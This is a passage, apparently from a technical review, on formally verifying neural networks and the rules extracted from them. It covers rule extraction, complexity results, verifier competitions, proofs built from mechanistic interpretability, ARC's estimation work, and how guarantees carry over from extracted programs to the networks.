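For the last rule, step 2 assumes that the unit fires, so 4a + 1.5d must exceed 5. Since d is at most 1, the backward step raises the lower limit of a to 0.875. Since a is at most 1, it raises the lower limit of d to about 0.67. The intervals then stop shrinking. The only yes/no input left has a and d on and the others off. Running the unit on it gives 5.5, which exceeds 5, so this input is a genuine counterexample. If d's weight were 1 instead of 1.5, the sum could not exceed 5 and the method would prove all six rules.

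### Ten thousand rules for a robot arm

Thrun also used the method to extract rules from a network with five hidden units, which had learned from 8,192 examples to predict where the tip of a robot arm would be, given the angles of its joints. A position is safe if the tip stays above the table the arm stands on. The method started from a random position and gradually widened the intervals around it for as long as it could prove that the network's output stayed the same.

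One starting position had ten bounds, an upper and a lower one for each of five joints. The method removed eight of them, leaving the rule that the arm is safe if the second joint is at no more than 90.5° and the third at no more than 27.3°. This rule alone covers 17.1% of all joint positions. Later rules covered much less:

| Rules extracted | Share of joint positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
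| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Thrun writes that about 11 rules covered half the positions, but according to these figures it took more than 100. Rules became more specific close to the boundary between safe and unsafe positions. This boundary is curved, so no finite number of boxes can fill the space on either side of it. The uncovered 15.6% therefore lies largely near the boundary, where a guarantee would be most useful. The proofs also apply only to the network's predictions, so if the network is wrong about the arm, a position that a proved rule classifies as safe could still drive the tip into the table.

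Thrun doubted that any technique could turn arbitrary networks into rules that are both compact and accurate, and suggested that "neural networks are their own best description".

### Checking rules is co-NP-complete

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that deciding whether a rule holds of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A false rule therefore always has a short refutation that a computer can check quickly, but no known method for deciding whether a rule holds is fast for every rule and network. The result covers rules about single inputs, rules about weighted sums of inputs, M-of-N rules, and rules that an output must not fall when certain inputs rise.

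One can refute a false rule by listing which units are on and off for some counterexample, and which of the rule's conditions that input meets. Once these are fixed, only linear constraints remain, which a computer solves quickly, as described in the first section.

To show that the problem is also as hard as any in its class, Wurm translates a well-known hard problem, 3SAT, into rule checking. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to find values that make every clause true. The translation works like this:

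1. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1.
2. Two parts of the network compute clip(2x − 1), which stands for "x is true", and clip(1 − 2x), which stands for "x is false". Here clip limits a number to the range from 0 to 1, which takes only a few ReLU units.
3. For each clause, the network adds up the three corresponding values and clips the sum.
4. The output is ReLU(c₁ + … + c_q − (q − 1)), where c₁ to c_q are the values of the q clauses. It reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1.

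The rule to check is "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". If some true/false values satisfy the 3SAT formula, entering them as ones and zeros gives an output of 1, which breaks the rule. Conversely, any input that gives an output of 1 can be rounded to zeros and ones that satisfy the formula. This works even for intermediate inputs such as 0.8, because "x is true" and "x is false" can never both be above zero. The rule therefore holds exactly when nothing satisfies the formula, so a fast method for checking rules would also solve 3SAT quickly.

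This means that no verifier can be guaranteed to finish quickly on every network. If NP and co-NP are different classes, as most complexity theorists believe, some true rules also have no short proof. But this doesn't show that the networks people train are hard to verify. Even networks made from logical formulas are not always hard. The verification competition VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 such networks, based on random formulas with up to 100 variables. According to Ladner and colleagues, four verifiers solved all of them. Two others found a counterexample for each of the 50 formulas that had a solution, but could not prove any of the 50 rules that were true.

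Thrun's method verified extracted rules three decades before Wurm, who was not aware of any earlier attempt. Thrun also suggested learning a decision tree from the training data and using the method to check the tree's rules on the network. *Understanding and Verifying Neural Networks* (Gopinath, 2021) describes another example, a NASA tool called Prophecy that extracts rules whose conditions are patterns of unit activity. NASA has used it to give formal guarantees about image classifiers and aircraft controllers, among others. Wurm's contribution is to classify kinds of rules by how hard they are to check.

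Wurm also proves a result that partly supports Thrun's doubt. A finite set of rules can determine the function a ReLU network computes exactly only if that function is constant. Each rule limits the output to a fixed range or region, such as "between 2 and 3", so wherever the output varies, the function can be changed slightly without breaking any rule. This result applies to numerical outputs. It doesn't rule out exact rules for a classifier's decisions, such as those from NN2Rules, or exact trees whose leaves contain formulas.

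### Tighter bounds and branching

Modern verifiers also assume the rule's condition and the opposite of its conclusion, then look for a contradiction. But they compute tighter bounds, and when the bounds are still too loose, they split the problem into smaller cases.

Thrun recognised that validity interval analysis is too cautious because it handles each layer separately. Take a network that computes |x| + |y| with four units:

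ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y)

If x and y are between −1 and 1, the output is at most 2, but the method can't even prove that it never exceeds 2.5. Each of the four units has an output between 0 and 1, so the intervals allow a total of up to 4. Assuming that the total is above 2.5 doesn't narrow any interval, because any three units could exceed 2.5 without the fourth.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels x and leaves 1. The same is true for y, so the output is at most 2, which proves the rule.

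Straight-line bounds aren't always enough. For x between −1 and 1, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) never gives an output above zero. The upper bound for ReLU(x) is again (x + 1)/2, and the lower bound for ReLU(2x) can be any line sx with a slope s between 0 and 2. The best slope, s = ½, only proves that the output is at most ½. To prove an upper bound below ½, a verifier has to branch into cases. If x is positive, both units are on and the output is x − 2x = −x. Otherwise both are off and the output is 0, so the output is never above zero in either case.

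α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, combines these techniques and runs them on graphics processors. The α refers to optimising the slopes, and the β to a way of including the conditions of each branch in the bounds. A branch ends as soon as its bounds prove the rule or the verifier finds a counterexample.

Branching makes a large difference in practice. The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of rules for 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. One rule, explained in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, requires the network to repeat its previous advice of "clear of conflict" if two aircraft are at the same height and more than 12,000 feet apart. The benchmark has 186 checks across the 45 networks, some of which originally took days or never finished. α,β-CROWN completed all of them within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples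 to the other 47. SuperSimple, a baseline tool with similar bounds but no branching, proved only 54 of those 139.

### What verifiers can handle

In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 93.8%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on eight of the 24 benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
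|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Logical formulas | 100–35,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
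| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The verifier solved every task for a network with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the tasks for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The size of the input region also matters, because a larger region leaves more units that could be either on or off. Some tasks for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change. The success rates also depend on how the organisers and participants chose the tasks. For the vision transformers, they left out properties that were easy to prove or refute.

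Extracted rules usually cover much larger regions of the input space than these image properties do. The competition's practical benchmarks that most resemble extracted rules, such as collision avoidance and steering, use networks with only a few inputs. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a verifier could prove a broad rule about an image classifier.

A verifier's proof is also only as reliable as the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN made one error, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks without a detected error, although its developers created it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool. But the organisers usually don't know the right answers, so a wrong proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.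 Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that others can check.

Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, while computers run it with rounded ones. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a language for verification queries that makes this difference explicit. A verifier may calculate with real numbers only if the user permits it in the query, and a user who does so accepts that the result may not hold for the network as it actually runs.

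### Network and program in a single query

To check whether a program is equivalent to a network, one can combine them into a single system that gives both the same input. A verifier then searches a region of inputs for one on which their outputs differ. If none exists, the two are equivalent on the whole region.

For the four-input unit and the short rule, the query covers two cases. In the first, the rule holds but the unit doesn't fire. This is impossible because any two of a, b and c add up to at least 6. In the second, the unit fires although at most one of a, b and c is on. The largest possible sum is then 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, with a and d on. That is enough to make the unit fire, so this input is again the counterexample.

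For a decision tree, the query splits into one rule check per leaf. The tests on the path to the leaf form the condition, and the leaf's answer is the conclusion. If the conversion program is correct, Chang and colleagues' exact trees don't need these checks, because they are equivalent to their networks by construction.

The steering benchmark in the table comes close to this kind of check. Its creators approximated the network with linear formulas, each for one region. The verifier must prove that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula throughout the region. It proved this for 59 of the 60 tasks and found a counterexample for the other. Another benchmark includes networks that replace a database index, which records where data are stored. The specification is a list of input intervals with an output interval for each, so checking it amounts to comparing the network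 with a coarse table. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in that benchmark, which also covers two other uses of networks in computer systems.

The steering benchmark needed extra layers in the network to make the comparison possible. Roy and colleagues object to such workarounds because the verifier then checks a different system from the one in use. Their language instead allows several networks in one query, and lets users declare that two networks are identical or have the same structure with different weights. The verifier can then share its calculations between them. The 2026 competition included 50 queries about collision-avoidance networks with the same structure, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

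Most research on equivalence compares two networks, typically an original and a smaller version of it. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same class is co-NP-complete. Earlier work had shown the same for deciding whether their numerical outputs always differ by less than a given ε.

Joining two networks and bounding each one separately can give very loose results. If two identical networks have outputs between 0 and 1, separate bounds only show that the outputs differ by at most 1. Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, goes through both networks one layer at a time and also bounds the difference between them. This difference starts at zero because the inputs are the same, and grows only to the extent that the weights differ. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved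 equivalence to within ε in 352 checks, each covering one pair of networks and one region of inputs. The version of α,β-CROWN available at the time did so in 175. VeryDiff's approach needs two networks with matching layers and similar weights, so it would not help with a tree or a rule list.

Tracking the difference does not help to prove that two networks always choose the same class. Such a proof is usually impossible for large regions anyway, because making a network smaller changes some of its decisions. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the original network gives its chosen class a probability of at least δ. The network calculates these probabilities from a score for each class, and the condition implies that the chosen class leads every other score by at least

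ln(δ / (1 − δ))

At a δ of 90%, the lead is at least 2.2. This condition is linear, so a verifier can use it directly. On networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such properties and α,β-CROWN proved 18. The same weaker requirement could suit extracted programs, which also tend to disagree with their networks near the boundary between classes.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares two implementations of a large model without calculating bounds. It represents both as one graph of operations. A tool called Emerge then applies rewrite rules, each of which relates two sets of operations that always give the same result. If these rules show that the two final outputs are equivalent, the implementations compute the same function. This method suits two versions of the same calculation, such as versions with differently arranged weights,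 but it is unlikely to work for an extracted program that reaches its answers in another way.

### Probably approximately correct

When a proof is infeasible, sampling can give a weaker guarantee. A result is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs from a stated distribution. δ is the accepted risk that the samples are misleading.

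The previous section's limit of 3/n is a guarantee of this kind, with a δ of 5%. For any δ, one needs

n = (1/ε) × ln(1/δ)

samples without a failure. With both ε and δ at 5%, that is 60 samples. For an error rate of one in a million and a δ of 1%, it is about 4.6 million.

An algorithm such as L* proposes several automata in turn, and each test could accept a bad one. Da Silva and Yovine's formula, given earlier, therefore allows a risk of δ/2 for the first proposal, δ/4 for the second and so on, so the total is at most δ. Halving the risk each time requires (ln 2)/ε more samples, or about 14 when ε is 5%.

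The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the network's size or design, so this method works on networks that no verifier can handle. But if the input with only a and d on makes up one in 10,000 of the four-input unit's inputs, 60 samples will miss it 99.4% of the time. Validity interval analysis finds it however rare it is.

Some competition tools also use samples. NNV has a mode for large networks that uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for calculating a range that will contain new outputs with a stated probability. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the promising ones for the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as true if none of these outputs violates it. It correctly solved 157 of the 186 collision-avoidance tasks. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, it found 10 counterexamples and gave two wrong answers, while the two leading tools found 12 counterexamples.

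## Does understanding a network's mechanism make proofs about it shorter?

Understanding the mechanism has made proofs shorter on the very small networks where researchers have tried it, but the shorter proofs guarantee less. The verifiers in the previous section work without any account of the algorithm a network has learned. Someone who knows the algorithm can use it to decide which inputs to check together and which parts of the calculation to bound with little computation. The extracted algorithm only guides the proof, which is about the original weights. If the account of the algorithm is wrong, the guarantee gets weaker but remains true.

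### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a network's mechanism makes proofs about it shorter. They used 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head, no feedforward network, and vectors of 32 numbers. The networks differ only in their random seeds. On average, they answer correctly on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

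Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design. The second is the record of a computer running that calculation for one network. The record makes up almost the whole proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The simplest calculation runs the network on every input. It takes about 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion), gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

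To find shorter proofs, they first worked out how the networks solve the task:

- The network attends more to larger numbers. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number comes last.
- It copies what it attends to. Attending to a number raises that number's score more than any other's. This can fail for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.
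- The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without going through attention.

On the input 10, 25, 40, 38, the 40 gets about 92% of the attention and the 38 gets almost all the rest. The hardest case for 40 is an input where the other three numbers are all 39, and the 40 still gets 53%.

### Fewer cases to check

The first shortcut relies on how attention combines numbers. Each number in the input contributes a separate term, and the sum of these terms determines whether a particular wrong answer beats the right one. Suppose the input is again 10, 25, 40, 38. Either the 10 or the 25 has the term that favours the wrong answer more, and replacing the other number with a copy of that one can only make a mistake more likely. So if the network is right on both 10, 10, 40, 38 and 25, 25, 40, 38, it must also be right on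 the original input.

The proof then only has to check inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of cases scales with 64³ rather than 64⁴. The proof also assumes the least favourable order instead of checking each order separately. Most of the saving comes from calculating the attention and copying tables once, then reusing them for every case. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy.

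Still shorter proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. They treat all numbers well below the largest as one group, and assume that the input contains whichever of them does the most harm. This costs little in attention, because small numbers get almost none. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies altogether, including these:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
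| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a simplified attention table | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with a simplified direct path as well | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The simplified versions save nothing at this size, but one part of their cost grows more slowly as networks get larger.

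Anyone can run these networks on every input, so the proofs matter mainly as a test of the approach. They would save much more computation on longer inputs. According to Gross and colleagues' formulas, verifying a network that finds the largest of ten numbers would take roughly 2⁸⁴ operations by brute force, but only about 2²⁸ by checking combinations of three. A guarantee of at least 95.3% accuracy still leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong, although it actually fails on far fewer.

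### Why unexplained parts cost so much

A proof has to account for the parts of a network that nobody has explained. Gross and colleagues use pessimal ablation, which assumes that each unexplained part takes whatever values would do the most harm. An ordinary ablation might replace the part with its average value, but a proof has to cover every value that it hasn't ruled out.

Assuming the worst for each part separately can be far too cautious. Suppose two parts of a network both contribute to the right answer's lead. On half the inputs, the first contributes 10 and the second 0, and on the other half these are swapped. The lead is always 10, but the separate minimums add up to 0. Someone who knows which property of the input both parts depend on can move the second part's average effect for each value of that property into the first part, and recover the correct bound of 10. Without this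 step, the 70.2% guarantee in the table falls to 34.9%.

The problem gets worse when errors pass through several components. The attention table is the product of four matrices. Its main pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so replacing the whole table with this pattern causes only a small error. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying the individual matrices before multiplying them, which would have made the proof even shorter. But the worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

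A rough calculation shows why. Each entry in a product of these matrices can be a sum of 32 terms. If each term has an error of size 1 with a random sign, the errors typically add up to about √32, or 5.7, but in the worst case they add up to 32. A worst-case bound is nearly six times the typical error after one multiplication and about 180 times after three. A tighter proof would have to show that the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they do, in which case the problem would get worse with every layer.

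Better explanations led to better guarantees. Proofs of the same length tended to give stronger guarantees for networks whose attention table was closer to a single pattern. This suggests that one can use the strength of the guarantee to judge how complete an explanation is.

### Testing rival explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs in this way to compare explanations. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so the inputs are 14,400 possible pairs. Two earlier papers had given the incompatible explanations of such networks that Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite.

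Wu and colleagues found a structure that both papers had missed. In their account, the network's score for a possible answer depends only on how that answer differs from the right one. They turned this into a proof in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the idealised network prefers the right answer. If the explanation holds, this margin is the same for every input, so a single run is enough.
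3. For each input, bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs where the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

The calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues examined the networks and found 45 that did not follow their explanation. The guarantee averaged 91.7% for the other 55. The proofs they built from the earlier explanations guaranteed nothing for any network.

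Interventions on the networks were less informative. One of the earlier papers had supported its explanation by changing the networks' internal activity and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network that could not work as that paper proposed, and the results again favored its explanation. They regard a high guarantee as strong evidence for an explanation but a low one as only weak evidence against it, because a better proof might have given a higher guarantee.

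### Units as rectangles under a curve

The networks that find the largest number lack a feedforward part, usually the hardest part to explain. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the feedforward part of transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Each network has one layer with 512 feedforward units. Earlier research had shown that these networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, but had described the feedforward units only by listing their outputs for every input.

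Yip and colleagues found that the units together approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here φ runs once around the circle, c is a possible answer, and k is a multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each unit corresponds to one value of φ and calculates the area of one thin rectangle under the curve. The network does this for a few values of k and adds the results.

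The integral has a simple formula, so the proof only has to bound the difference between it and the rectangles. This takes a number of steps proportional to the number of units, however many inputs there are. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the actual difference was 3 to 5% of the integral's average size, but the best bounds they could prove were 48 to 70%. The bound is loose because it adds up the largest possible error of every rectangle, even though neighbouring errors partly cancel. It also covers only one component, so it doesn't guarantee that the network adds correctly.

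The researchers repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. Of the 151 networks in total, 100 had the expected structure in every unit, and most of those came close to the integral for most values of k.

### Circuits with guarantees

Another approach uses general-purpose verifiers to prove that a circuit, the part of a network that supposedly produces a behaviour, matches the whole network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) combines the circuit and the full network in a single query, like the equivalence checks in the previous section. It uses α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs differ by at most a chosen δ for every input in a region, such as all small changes to an image. A second kind of guarantee requires the circuit to give nearly the right output whatever activity the rest of the network could produce on inputs from the region.

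To find such a circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. It removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still meets the requirement. This doesn't always give the smallest circuit. For example, a network might use exclusive or to combine three components that compute x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two x₁'s cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any one component changes the output, so the algorithm would keep all three, even though removing both x₁'s together would leave the output unchanged. Hadad and colleagues also give algorithms with stronger guarantees that the circuit is small, but these need more computation.

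They tested this on standard image networks from verification research. Circuits found by sampling could stop matching their networks after tiny changes to the input, whereas the new circuits came with a proof that they matched throughout the region. But a region around a few images is a small part of all possible inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both this approach and that of Gross and colleagues still work only on small models, because proofs are hard to scale to modern transformers.

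Other proofs cover a single property of attention or of the output. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) take an observation about one input, such as which positions an attention head attends to most, and prove that it holds for all inputs in a neighbourhood. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) prove that after certain texts, a trained transformer's output stays the same whatever text is added, up to a given length. They tested their algorithm for proving this on a single-layer transformer, though unlike Gross and colleagues' networks it included a feedforward network and layer normalisation.

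### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, wants to keep reasoning from the weights but give up strict proof. Its methods treat the unexplained parts as random noise instead of assuming that they behave as badly as possible. In the calculation with 32 errors, the estimate would be 5.7 instead of 32.

ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a report on its work in 2025, explains the aim with an example. Suppose a network does something catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to measure how often this happens. If we know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, we can estimate the three probabilities with about three million samples in total, then multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸.

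The estimate in this example would be far too low if the same unusual input triggered all three conditions. The true probability would then be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A proof would have to rule out such a connection, while an estimate only has to account for the connections included in its explanation.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that can be used to make estimates from the weights at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Accuracy is averaged over many questions about the network, because an explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question. The estimates must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not defined formally. Suppose we have no explanation of a network and start with an estimate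 of 0 for its average output, then run it on 100 inputs and get 1 each time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would change the estimate only for those 100 inputs, because there is no explanation for why the others would behave the same way.

Besides giving up certainty, ARC expects the explanations to be as incomprehensible to people as the networks, and usable only by an algorithm. It also doesn't require the algorithm to check whether an explanation is true. In Gross and colleagues' approach, a false explanation can only weaken the guarantee, but in ARC's it could make the estimate wrong. ARC responds that a program would build the explanation while the network trains, and that the resulting estimates would be accurate on average over training runs.

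### Random networks

ARC has its best results on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of feedforward networks with random weights when the inputs are normally distributed. The method starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes them.

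For example, if x has a standard normal distribution, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each average 0.40, so their sum averages 0.80. The next layer also depends on the variance of the sum. Accounting for the fact that one unit is off whenever the other is on gives the correct variance, 0.36, while assuming the units are independent would give 0.68. More accurate versions of the method also track relationships among three or more units.

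On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was sometimes as accurate as sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. Its theoretical advantage grows in proportion to the network's width. The theorem applies to the average over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee the result for any particular network, and it assumes polynomial units instead of ReLU. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper.

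According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. With the computation needed for N samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities as low as 1/(100N) to within 30%. N samples would usually include no such event. But the method relies on the weights being random. In a trained network, relationships among many units can matter much more, and the method would need an explanation that identifies which ones to track.

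### Trained networks with 10 to 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, shows how far this is from working on trained networks. It is a collection of tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a few numbers and give the position of the second largest:

| Parameters | Numbers in input | Network's accuracy | Estimate from the weights | Accuracy of a version built by hand |
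|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | much cheaper than sampling | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | about as good as sampling | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling | 99% |

The smallest network divides its inputs into six regions and applies one linear formula in each. The formula always gives the right answer in four regions but is very slightly off in the other two, so the network makes mistakes when the two numbers are almost equal. ARC used the size of this flaw to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000, which is close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

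This doesn't work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the network with 432 parameters, ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden units do. Some track the largest number so far while leaving out a particular one. This was enough to design a better network by hand, with 22 hidden units, but most of the other 11 units in the trained network remain unexplained. ARC also has no good way to account for the errors in its description of the five. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to find an estimate that matches sampling on this network.

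In the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, ARC's head of research still describes this goal as surprisingly difficult (Hilton, 2026). ARC has also tried to estimate how likely rare outputs are in language models with one to four layers. *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using the models' internals did better than simple sampling but worse than methods that only run the model on inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely.

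Even if good explanations exist, finding them may be too hard. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* argues that explaining anything interesting requires working out how a network divides its limited capacity among tasks, which nobody knows how to do. According to a later reply, ARC's newer plan, which uses separate estimators for different amounts of computation, no longer seems to need this. The results on random networks fit that plan because they require no explanation, but they don't show that anyone can find the explanations that trained networks would need.

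## Does a proof about the extracted program carry over to the original network?

A proof about the extracted program carries over to the original network if someone also proves that the network stays close enough to the program. If someone has only measured how often the two agree, the result is a probability instead of a guarantee, and testing the network directly would often give the same probability.

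### Identical outputs

Anything proved about the program's outputs on a set of inputs is also true of the network's outputs if one of the equivalence checks described earlier has proved that the program and the network give the same output on every input in that set.

For a policy, a proof about the program carries over if the network chooses the same action as the program in every state the program can reach. If both start in the same state, they take the same action, reach the same next state, and so on, so the network never reaches a state that the program doesn't. Suppose someone has proved that a cart-pole program never lets the pole tilt by more than 10°. A network that agrees with the program in all the states the program can reach also stays within 10°, even if it would act differently at 20°.

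An equivalence proof is itself a proof about the network, so it may be no easier than proving the specification on the network directly. It is most useful when there are many specifications to check, because the same equivalence proof can be reused for each one. No separate proof is needed if the extraction method guarantees equivalence, as it does for Chang and colleagues' exact trees.

### Outputs that differ by at most ε

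A proof about the program can carry over to the network even if their numerical outputs differ. Suppose a verifier has proved that the two outputs never differ by more than ε on the same input. If the specification requires an output of at most 10, and the program's output never exceeds 10 − ε, then the network's output never exceeds 10.

Some specifications need a larger margin because they compare two outputs, each of which can be off. Verma and colleagues proved that one of their racing programs changes its acceleration command by less than 0.49 from one step to the next while engine speed is nearly constant. If the network's command were always within 0.05 of the program's, the network's command would change by less than 0.49 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.59. If a classifier's scores can each be off by ε, the network is guaranteed to choose the same class as the program only when the program's top score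 exceeds its second-highest by more than 2ε.

Small differences can also add up over a run. Suppose each step multiplies the existing gap between the program's run and the network's by at most L, and the difference in their actions adds at most e. After T steps, the gap is at most

e × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹)

If ε is 0.001 and there are 50 steps, this bound is just under 0.01 when L is 0.9, but 1.16 when L is 1.1. Even a tiny ε may therefore be too large in a system that magnifies errors.

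One way around this is to prove the stronger claim that the program stays safe even if each of its actions is changed by up to ε. The network's action always differs from the program's by at most ε, so the proof covers the network too.

### A measured rate of disagreement

Usually nobody has proved anything about the link, and there is only a measured disagreement rate, δ. Imagine running the program and the network from the same starting state, with the same random events in the environment. The two runs are identical until they reach a state where the program and the network choose different actions. The probability that this happens at some point in T steps is at most the sum of the probabilities for each step:

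Pr[the network leaves the program's path within T steps] ≤ Tδ

Here δ is the average disagreement rate over the states that the program visits in those T steps. If δ is 0.01% and T is 1,000, the bound is 10%, close to the exact figure of 9.5% that would hold if disagreements occurred independently at each step. If the program is proved safe, the network is therefore safe in at least 90% of runs. The proof doesn't cover runs in which the two disagree, and in those the network may do something harmless or something disastrous.

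Comparing the network with a proven program gives no stronger a statistical guarantee than testing the network directly for accidents. By the 3/n rule from the section on faithfulness, 30 runs without a disagreement give 95% confidence that the network disagrees with the program in less than 10% of runs, just as 30 runs without an accident give 95% confidence that it has accidents in less than 10% of runs. The second test needs no program or proof. Either approach needs about three million runs to lower the limit to one in a million. The program helps mainly when a disagreement is easier to detect than an accident, for example because the harm would appear only long after the run.

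The disagreement rate also has to be measured on states from the program's or the network's own runs. Both work, because the two runs coincide until the first disagreement. A rate measured on randomly generated states or on training data is not a reliable estimate of the rate in those runs.

Even a correctly measured rate gives no worst-case guarantee, because it is an average over typical runs. The proof that VIPER's tree never loses toy Pong covers every starting position, but a measured rate of agreement with the network would cover only the positions that are likely to come up. An opponent who can choose the input may be able to cause a disagreement every time. With the parity network described earlier, for example, they could enter a 1 followed by seven 0s.

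A counterexample is much easier to transfer than a proof. If the program violates the specification on some input, one can run the network on the same input and check whether it also violates the specification.

### Rules from a flight controller

Engineers can still use extracted rules when proofs about them would not carry over to the original network, as in NASA's work on a modified F-15 fighter in the early 2000s. The aircraft's experimental control system was meant to keep it flying well after a failure such as a stuck rudder. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) describes the system's two kinds of network. The first learned the aircraft's stability coefficients before the flight and then stayed fixed. These coefficients describe how the aircraft responds to airflow and to its controls. The second, called a dynamic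 cell structure (DCS), kept learning during the flight to correct for damage.

Engineers could check the fixed network by comparing its outputs with known values and confirming that its weights were unchanged after being loaded into the aircraft. These checks are not enough for a network that changes in flight, and Mackall and colleagues wrote that researchers were still studying how to verify one.

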